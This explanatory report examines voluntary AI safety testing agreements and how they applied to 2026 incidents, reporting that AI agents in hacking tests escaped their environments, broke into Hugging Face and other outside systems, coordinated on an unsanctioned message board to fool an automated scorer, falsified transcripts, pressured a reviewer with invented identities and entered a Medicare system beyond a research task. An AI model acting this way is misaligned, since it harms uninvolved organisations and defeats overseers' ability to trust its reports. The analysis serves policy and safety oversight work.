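# Voluntary AI safety testing agreements after security breaches at frontier labs: design and enforceability

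## What a voluntary testing agreement is

Under a voluntary AI safety testing agreement, a company that builds AI models lets an outside body test them, although no law requires it to. Governments have sought such agreements since 2023, and companies have also made looser public promises at the White House and at international summits. Those promises came under strain in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) acted against outside computer systems without permission. New promises followed these incidents, which happened during tests at several companies and a government testing institute.

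The agreements concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that roughly match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A pre-deployment test takes place before the company releases a model to customers or the public. However, a company can use a model internally before release, or without ever releasing it. If the company has promised to test models only before public launches, its promise does not cover this internal deployment.

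An evaluator examines the model, for example to see whether it could help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon, while an external auditor checks whether the company's own controls work. A company with excellent controls may still have a dangerous model, so a favorable audit cannot replace an evaluation.

The US government's evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed under a reform announced by the Commerce Secretary (NIST, 2025). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence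 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI's official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a government research body that tests leading systems before their public release and informs policymakers. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reviews companies' safety claims.

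The practice dates to 21 July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more joined that September. In November 2023, governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in England and adopted joint testing as a shared aim. Sixteen companies made a more detailed pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both and, as MeriTalk reported, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed the latest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026.

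### Who promises what to whom

Promises about testing take four forms: joint pledges, signed agreements with a testing body, companies' own published policies, and voluntary codes backed by statute. People often call all four "commitments", which hides many of the differences between them.

In a joint pledge, several companies make the same public promise at once. The standard example is the White House commitments of July 2023, in which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised internal and external security testing of their systems before release, carried out partly by independent experts. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the fact sheet as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It is unclear to whom the companies made the promise, and nothing in the text entitles the government or anyone else to demand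 a test.

Of the four forms, only a signed agreement is a testing agreement in the strict sense, because it is the only one in which a company arranges to give a particular body access. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding, a document setting out how two parties mean to work together, with the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute was to receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. This arrangement also makes the testing body's independence important. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in a story that PBS News published as *AP sources* (2026), reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

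A company can also write and publish its own rules, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company tells the public how it will judge and handle severe risks, and it can change the rules. The Seoul pledge made this a common practice. Its sixteen signatories, which included Google, Microsoft, South Korea's Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish such a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The pledge allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company explains the change publicly (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

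Unlike these agreements, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is backed by a statute, the EU AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, described as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A company that signs assures the Commission that it intends to follow the code. Under the terms in the Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), someone with authority to bind the company should sign, and the Commission then focuses its enforcement on whether the company adheres to the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are on the Commission's list of signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed.

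### The seven terms

An agreement of any form has to settle seven matters before anyone can tell whether a company has kept it. The July 2023 commitments are a useful test case because their full text is public, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and later pledges borrowed from it.

| Term | What the parties must decide | The July 2023 commitments |
|---|---|---|
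| Whom it binds | Which companies owe the test, and who may carry it out | Seven companies, later fifteen; no named tester |
| Which models | Where the line of capability or novelty runs | Generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier |
| When | How long before release or internal use the test must happen | Before major public releases; no minimum period |
| What access | How much of the model the tester can reach, and for how long | Blank |
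| What the tests cover | Which dangers the tester looks for | Five areas of risk |
| Who learns the result | Whether findings go to the company, a government or the public | The public, with an exception for sensitive findings |
| What follows a bad result | Whether the company must fix, delay or withhold the model | Blank |

The text is at its most specific on the subject matter of the tests. The companies promised red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a system fail or do harm, and agreed to give significant attention to five areas:

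- biological, chemical and radiological risks, including help with designing or acquiring weapons;
- hacking, including the discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including control of physical equipment;
- a model's capacity to copy itself;
- risks to society such as bias and discrimination.

The scope is less definite. It covers only models more powerful overall than "any currently released models", including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. If "currently" refers to July 2023, nearly every later flagship model is covered. If the threshold rises as new models are released, a company doesn't have to test a new model that only equals a rival's best. The companies that signed at Seoul avoided this problem by defining frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

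The companies tied their testing regime to "major public releases". That trigger suits a consumer product but is a poor fit for a model that is first used inside the laboratory. The text also sets no minimum testing period, so a tester who received the model a day before launch would have no grounds in the text to complain.

The lack of terms on access matters because access limits what a tester can learn. A tester who can only type questions into the finished product will learn how well it refuses dangerous requests. To find out what the underlying model could do if someone got around the refusals, the tester generally needs a version without them, and time to work on it. The 2023 text calls for a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" testing regime that draws on independent experts, but does not specify who those experts are or what they may see. An Associated Press report from the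 day of the announcement, which appeared as Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023), noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, covering their safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, and the results of adversarial tests of its "fitness for deployment". They may withhold findings about dangerous capabilities where disclosure would be irresponsible. Some exception is unavoidable, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon would be hazardous to publish, but under the text each company decides what to withhold.

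The most serious omission is a rule for what happens when tests show that a model is unfit for release. A company could commission thorough tests, receive alarming results, publish them and release the model the next day, and it would still have kept its promises on testing and reporting. The preamble includes a duty to make sure that products are safe before their introduction to the public, but it provides no measure of "safe", so outsiders cannot check whether a company has met that duty.

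The summit pledges filled some of these gaps. At Bletchley, the participants widened the timing of tests, acknowledging that they should take place both before and after deployment, but stated this only as an aim. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), eleven governments (counting the European Union as one) and ten companies and company divisions "recognised" the importance of working together on testing and announced a "shared objective", but no company promised to hand over a particular model. The most tangible result of the meeting was the British institute, which the UK launched there to test the next generation of models.

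The Seoul commitments are far stronger than the 2023 promise and include the consequence it lacked. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to state in advance what it would do if a model reached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also agreed to assess risks across a model's whole life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate", and then judges whether its own model has crossed them.

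The Seoul commitments also left the question of access unsettled. The signatories agreed to consider results from independent evaluators and governments where appropriate, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks. A company could satisfy the second clause by saying that outsiders take no part, although that would be hard to reconcile with the external red-teaming that the same companies endorsed as current best practice. The agreements signed in August 2024 addressed this gap by giving a named institute access to the models.

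### Voluntary and unenforceable

An agreement is voluntary if a company is free not to join, and unenforceable if nobody has a remedy when a company that has joined breaks it. Neither property implies the other. A lease, for example, is voluntary, but courts will enforce it. The two are easy to confuse because the best-known AI pledges seem to be both voluntary and unenforceable.

The White House commitments were voluntary and contained no remedy if a company broke them. Their drafters called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. When a second group of companies joined, the White House described the commitments as a bridge to government action. The general law on contracts or on misleading the public may still provide a remedy.

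A promise can be precise without being enforceable. The signatories of the 2026 Accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but their pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The deadline makes a broken pledge easier to spot but does not by itself give anyone the power to act on it.

Signing the European code is voluntary and is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and, in the European Commission's words, "demonstrate compliance through other means". Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those requirements by demanding documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation and requiring corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide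 annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The same statute also shows that a compulsory duty can lack an enforcer for a time. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). For models already on the market when the rules began to apply, enforcement cannot begin until August 2027.

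## The security breaches of 2026 and the promises in force

When AI agents began breaking into outside systems in 2026, the companies that built them had promised a lot about testing but very little about accidents. The pledges and agreements in force at the time covered only some types of breach, so whether any company broke its promises depends on the type of breach.

### Three kinds of breach

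In an outward breach, a lab's own agents get into someone else's systems. In an inward breach, outsiders reach a lab's models or data. In a safeguard bypass, users get a released model to do something its developer meant to block, and they may never enter a system without permission. Pre-deployment testing is best suited to safeguard bypasses, because it mostly measures what a determined user could get out of a model. A reported bypass prompted the US government to use export controls in June 2026, but nearly all the incidents that companies disclosed that summer were outward breaches.

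A reported inward breach in April 2026 involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic had limited to a small group of partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, reported that a handful of other people had been using it since its launch through a system linked to a contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. According to Tom's Hardware, a worker at the contractor got in first, then opened the model to colleagues.

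The July 2023 White House commitments come close to covering this case. The companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against intruders and disloyal insiders. But the reported access was to the running model, not its weights. A company can lose control over who uses a model even when its weights are secure, and the 2023 promise does not cover that.

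### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest breach to reach outside a lab hit Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was running an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, with safeguards reduced so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents escaped their isolated environment through flaws in shared infrastructure and searched for help with their tasks. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

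Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the breach. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system, with more than 17,000 recorded events and unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know whose model had carried it out.

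OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was going on, which Fortune (2026) counted among the main takeaways from the company's later technical report. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. Two days later a security alert inside OpenAI set off a separate investigation, and on 20 July staff found credentials that matched the ones stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

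A day from discovery to public disclosure is fast, but OpenAI handled the earlier warnings much worse. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, a second alert led to evidence that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

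OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. Some employees knew about the unauthorised communication, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not grasp its significance. This is a problem for any promise to report incidents, because a company can only report what reaches somebody with the authority to report it.

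OpenAI says that the breach did not affect its own customers' data, but agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In a 28 July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other online services. The update mentioned a few more accounts that agents had accessed during other tests, and OpenAI said it would keep notifying the services' owners directly.

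#### What METR found

OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine what its agents had done. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August, with access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

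METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they worked together to find a way to cheat that all of them could use.

METR and OpenAI give different explanations for why the agents broke in. OpenAI first said they did so to obtain test solutions, and in August it still described the search for solutions as a primary driver. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. That is worse for anyone who relies on test results, because a method for fooling the scorer could compromise the whole evaluation rather than the single task affected by a stolen answer.

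Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale. An outside auditor normally has little evidence besides such records, so a testing agreement that grants access to logs also needs some assurance that the logs are genuine.

The investigation has limits, most of which METR disclosed itself. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and METR looked almost entirely at the last week. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR stated that no redaction was important to its conclusions except where its report noted otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for its experiments. It relied heavily on AI agents to read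 the transcripts and described the agents as often unreliable.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They also wrote that this had influenced some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. The report is good evidence of how the agents behaved in the week of the attack, but it can't show whether OpenAI responded properly to the warnings, because OpenAI never asked METR to look at that.

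### Anthropic's four cases and a shared tester

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began on 23 July and within a day had found three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model had entered an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

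The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had noticed nothing. One of the models broke into a company's database, and Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used what it obtained to get into a security company. Hugging Face detected its intruder without help, but these victims learned of theirs only because Anthropic went looking, which it did only because OpenAI had gone public.

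Anthropic's first search missed a break-in from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August, among other runs the search had overlooked, while collecting transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The company found no other case of similar severity. The wider search is a much better basis for thinking the list is complete, but it still relies on Anthropic checking its own records with its own model.

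Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It said that the prompts had told Claude it had no internet access, a configuration error had left the connection open, and Claude had mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. After a fuller analysis, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now faulted the models themselves for interpreting the evidence in ways that justified continuing and for being willing to risk harm to finish a task.

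The revision matters for the design of agreements because an error in the test environment suggests that the tester was at fault rather than the developer of a reckless model. It also suggests that agreements should set two reporting deadlines, an early one for notifying victims and a later one for a full explanation. The affected organisations needed to hear within days, but the first account of the cause was wrong in an important respect and took weeks to correct.

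All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which Anthropic's July report identifies as Irregular. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes an Irregular test in which OpenAI models reached the public internet through a configuration error and exploited a real site, treating it as part of the exercise. CyberScoop dates this incident to 29 July, two days after Anthropic had told Irregular about the first three. A tester with several clients can repeat the same fault in tests for different labs, and an agreement between one lab and one tester does nothing by itself to ensure that the other labs are warned.

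*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), published in Infosecurity Magazine on 6 August, lists Meta among the companies that disclosed testing incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

### The Australian Medicare case

An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government system while researching public spending on medicines. It reportedly got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, dates the event to 18 June 2026. Australian officials said that the agent had read public and non-public files and written files to an internal server, but that they knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI notified the Australian government.

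Mascellino's article groups this case with the testing incidents, but the database describes a research task. If the database is right, the case is more troubling than its modest damage suggests, because the agent was looking up spending figures and had not been asked to attack anything. In a hacking test, the model is instructed to attack something, so a company can attribute an attack on the wrong target to the nature of the exercise.

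Australia also shows that a company's legal exposure extends beyond its promises. The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australian criminal and privacy law could apply when an AI system accesses data without permission. California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

### The British institute's own test

Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks and run it 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

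That ratio is easy to overinterpret because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Both models had plenty of opportunity, with Mythos 5 accounting for 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. The Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it thought that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and more because of human vigilance than any technical barrier.

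AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute notified GitHub, where most of the activity took place, before publishing its report on 4 August. It also contacted other affected parties and plans to have METR carry out an independent review. OpenAI acknowledged the case on the day AISI published.

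This incident was detected faster than any of the others, but still partly by luck. AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, and the alert came from general network monitoring after the agents had been active for up to three days. The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider.

### Which promises covered the events

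All the companies involved had made promises about testing, but few of those promises applied to what happened. In the table, "covered" means that a promise's wording applied to the event itself rather than to the test in which it occurred.

| Incident | Closest promise in force | Did its wording cover the event? | Did a voluntary promise call for a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 (inward) | July 2023 promise to protect unreleased weights | No, if outsiders only used the model | European code, if the incident was serious |
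| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 (outward) | Seoul pledge to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", during training | In part; nothing specific on containing a model under test | European code, if serious |
| Anthropic's four cases, from January 2026 (outward) | July 2023 promise of outside testing before release | No; the company was carrying out such testing | European code, if serious |
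| OpenAI models at Irregular, July 2026 (outward) | The same | No, for the same reason | European code, if serious |
| Meta, reported August 2026 (outward) | July 2023 and Seoul pledges | Not clearly | Not under the European code, which Meta did not sign |
| OpenAI and Australian Medicare, June 2026 (outward) | July 2023 promise to test before major releases, if the model was a released one | No; the promise concerns testing, not later conduct | European code, if serious |
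| UK AISI's test, July 2026 (outward) | The developers' grant of access to the institute | No; the access made the test possible | The pledges bind developers, not the tester |

The last column depends almost entirely on the European code. Companies that signed its safety and security chapter committed to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the Commission's AI Office. It is hard to say whether the summer's breaches qualify, because the Act limits the term to grave outcomes such as deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. It is also debatable whether the commitment covers research models that a company never puts on the European market.

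The American promises are weaker on this point. Under the July 2023 commitments, companies publish reports about products, one for each significant new model they release. The US institute described its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as covering access to models and feedback on safety. It did not mention incidents, although the agreements themselves may go further. OpenAI promised to review the Hugging Face attack under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on severe risks, which meant review by an internal advisory group and its Safety and Security Committee. None of this settles whether a statute required a report.

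The companies did more than their promises required. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all contacted victims and published long accounts that included embarrassing facts. But each chose when to publish and how far back to search. According to The Decoder, METR has called on companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

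The White House Accord of 29 September was the first pledge to address outward breaches directly, and it came after all of these breaches had happened. As Mascellino summarises it, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. If the Accord had been in force in July, OpenAI would have found it very hard to argue that it had complied. The Accord's reporting rules are more modest. Internal and external auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so a company could follow the rules fully without telling the organisation that its agents had broken into.

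The word "ensure" also sets a demanding standard. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic cautions that simulations may not reliably predict real behavior. Still, if the true rate is anywhere near these figures, a company can keep the Accord's promise only by containing its models properly, because it can't yet rely on them to avoid harmful actions.

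### A breach before any release

The Hugging Face attack shows that promises tied to a model's public release are poorly suited to internal tests. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI stressed that the more capable of the two models was a research prototype, "never intended for public release". This was partly reassuring, because no customer was about to receive the model, but it also meant that no promise triggered by a public release applied to it. As a result, nobody had to test the model by a set date or publish the results.

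An unreleased model can harm people outside the lab. Hugging Face was not a customer of the model and had no part in the test, yet it suffered much of the damage. AISI drew the same lesson from its own case, warning that harm can come from agents in internal research settings as well as from people misusing public models. Before July 2026, a defender of release-based promises could reasonably argue that the public doesn't need protection from a model it cannot use, and that outside tests of every research prototype would slow the work for little gain.

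The Seoul pledge is the promise most likely to have applied, because its duty to assess risks applies even before a release. OpenAI could fairly say that a hacking test is such an assessment. Once it understood the danger, it also did much of what the pledge calls for. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model, and it later moved the weights into restricted storage. But it took these steps after the attack and by its own judgement. The pledge let each company decide what counted as intolerable, so nobody outside OpenAI could have invoked it on 27 June, when staff let the test continue.

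A promise that covered internal models would need a different trigger, such as the start of testing with safeguards off or a model reaching a stated level of ability. It would also have to cover the company's conduct during the test, because in this case OpenAI tested a dangerous model diligently but in an environment that could not contain it.

### A breach caused by the safety test

The cases at AISI and Irregular are more awkward because the tests were themselves a way of keeping earlier promises. Companies had pledged to let independent experts look for dangerous abilities, and developers let those experts switch off the models' protective filters for that purpose. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its first three cases. OpenAI reported that in its follow-up tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could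 fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT product's instructions and software.

The incidents may reveal little about ordinary use, and AISI itself warned against generalising from a few events under unusual conditions. But the same figures suggest that deeper access makes a test more dangerous as well as more informative, and the negotiators of the early testing agreements concentrated on making tests informative. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits a similar oversight in the company's own security work that spring, which tightened defences broadly but missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

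Responsibility is hard to assign when a test goes wrong. In the Irregular cases, Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the environment gave it access, and neither party had checked. AISI had opened the connection on purpose and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Errors in some of its tasks also led agents to believe that the tasks had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved when the task was sound, so the model's developer can't put all the blame on the tester. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and it has since asked outside testers to commit to stricter practices.

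That was a generous choice, and another company might have chosen differently. The people who faced the agents' deception and break-ins had no agreement with the developer or the tester. If an agreement doesn't settle in advance who must stop a runaway test and who must notify those people, the developer and the tester each have a reason to wait for the other. AISI contacted GitHub and the other affected parties itself, and Anthropic contacted the companies whose systems its models had entered.

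## Which models are tested, when and with what access

When OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, US officials were nearly six weeks into designing a new way to test such models. Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave them until 1 August to write a voluntary framework for early government access. CAISI already had testing agreements with five developers. The order and the agreements differ on most of the terms that determine how much a tester can find out.

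### Section 3 of Order 14409

The order's third section, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains all the testing provisions. Three departments are in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, so CAISI, the government's specialist AI testing body within Commerce, has a supporting role.

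The departments must first build a classified benchmarking process, a set of tests that measure how well AI models can hack. They must also set a threshold on those tests, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The wording leaves it a little unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models have reached it. Either way, the executive branch makes the decision, and officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

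The developer can then ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and if so it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order counts the 30 days back from that release to partners, although news reports usually describe them as 30 days before public release. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and launched it generally on 9 July. Under the order's wording, a full 30-day window for that model would have opened in late May, six weeks before the public launch.

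The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and an earlier section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. So the window is partly a head start for defenders, who can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable one. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the window as an exclusive preview for the US government. Like the July 2023 commitments, the order sets no pass mark and no rule for what happens if a model turns out to be alarmingly good at hacking.

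Section 3 ends by disclaiming any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration gave up little, because it could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, as the law and policy journal Just Security pointed out, and the order invokes none. Section 5 also expressly preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. The Center for American Progress argues that voluntary review has since become licensing in practice.

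Developers get no guarantees in return. Under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company could not rely on it in court if its review took too long.

### Fourteen, thirty or ninety days

The draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access to a model. Trump rejected that draft hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns. Some in industry had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. The signed order set the limit at 30 days. All three figures are maximums, so a company that gave the government access for only a weekend would still comply with the order's text.

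Fourteen days is enough to run existing tests. Testers can score a model on a prepared set of hacking problems, compare it with earlier models and warn the developer if it scores much higher. They would struggle to design and run new tests in response to the first results. For comparison, METR had time to examine little more than one week of activity during its six-day visit to OpenAI.

Thirty days leaves enough time to fix a weakness. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* recounts that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June after learning of a way around their safeguards, and lifted the controls on the public version on 30 June after progress on the problem. A similar cycle of finding a weakness, fixing it and checking the fix fits into a month but not two weeks. The James Madison Institute, which warns against creating a regulatory choke point,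 thought a few weeks would give the government time to identify threats and coordinate a response.

A 90-day window would allow slower work, such as experiments on whether amateurs succeed at a dangerous task more often with the model's help, or a serious effort to patch vulnerable infrastructure. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank supportive of the administration, estimates that in early 2026 the models companies used internally were about two months ahead of the public frontier. Testers given 90 days would therefore often receive an unfinished model, and their results might not hold for the released version. Developers also have a commercial objection, because a three-month wait could use up much of a model's time at the frontier.

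De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the handling of GPT-5.6 also left undefined what starts the testing period, what justifies extending it and what happens when it expires. De Mooy proposes that a developer should be free to release the model when the period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. That would protect developers from an open-ended hold, but an understaffed testing office would miss its chance to finish testing. The proposal therefore works only if the period is long enough for the staff available.

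### The August framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that officials had finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the document with a larger group of companies, but they did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or a month later, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Officials also declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement with it,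 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The order makes the benchmark secret but not the framework, so the administration has chosen not to publish the framework. Defenders of that choice cite national security and say the document is still changing, according to *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal report (Mitchell, 2026).

People briefed on the meetings have described some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model has state-of-the-art capabilities, poses national security risks and is closed-source, meaning that its developer keeps the weights private. The framework does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks. Officials encouraged companies to send versions as close as possible to release. Reviewers would come from various parts of the administration, and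 the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

This definition fits awkwardly with the order, because an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) with exceptional hacking skill would qualify under the order's text but fall outside the framework as reported. Mitchell found that officials were considering whether to add open models later. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. He is surely right, because the framework depends on developers who want to cooperate with Washington. That is a weaker reason for leaving out American open models, whose developers could submit a model before release as easily as anyone else. The case for testing open models is also stronger than for closed ones, because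 nobody can recall the weights after release.

A reported limit on employee access could matter more than any of these terms. According to Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean that a company's own staff might have to use a model less while the government examined it. If so, the framework would restrict internal deployment for a month, which the 2023 commitments never did. But the phrase could also refer only to the copy the government holds. The difference would matter a great deal to a lab that uses its newest model for its own research.

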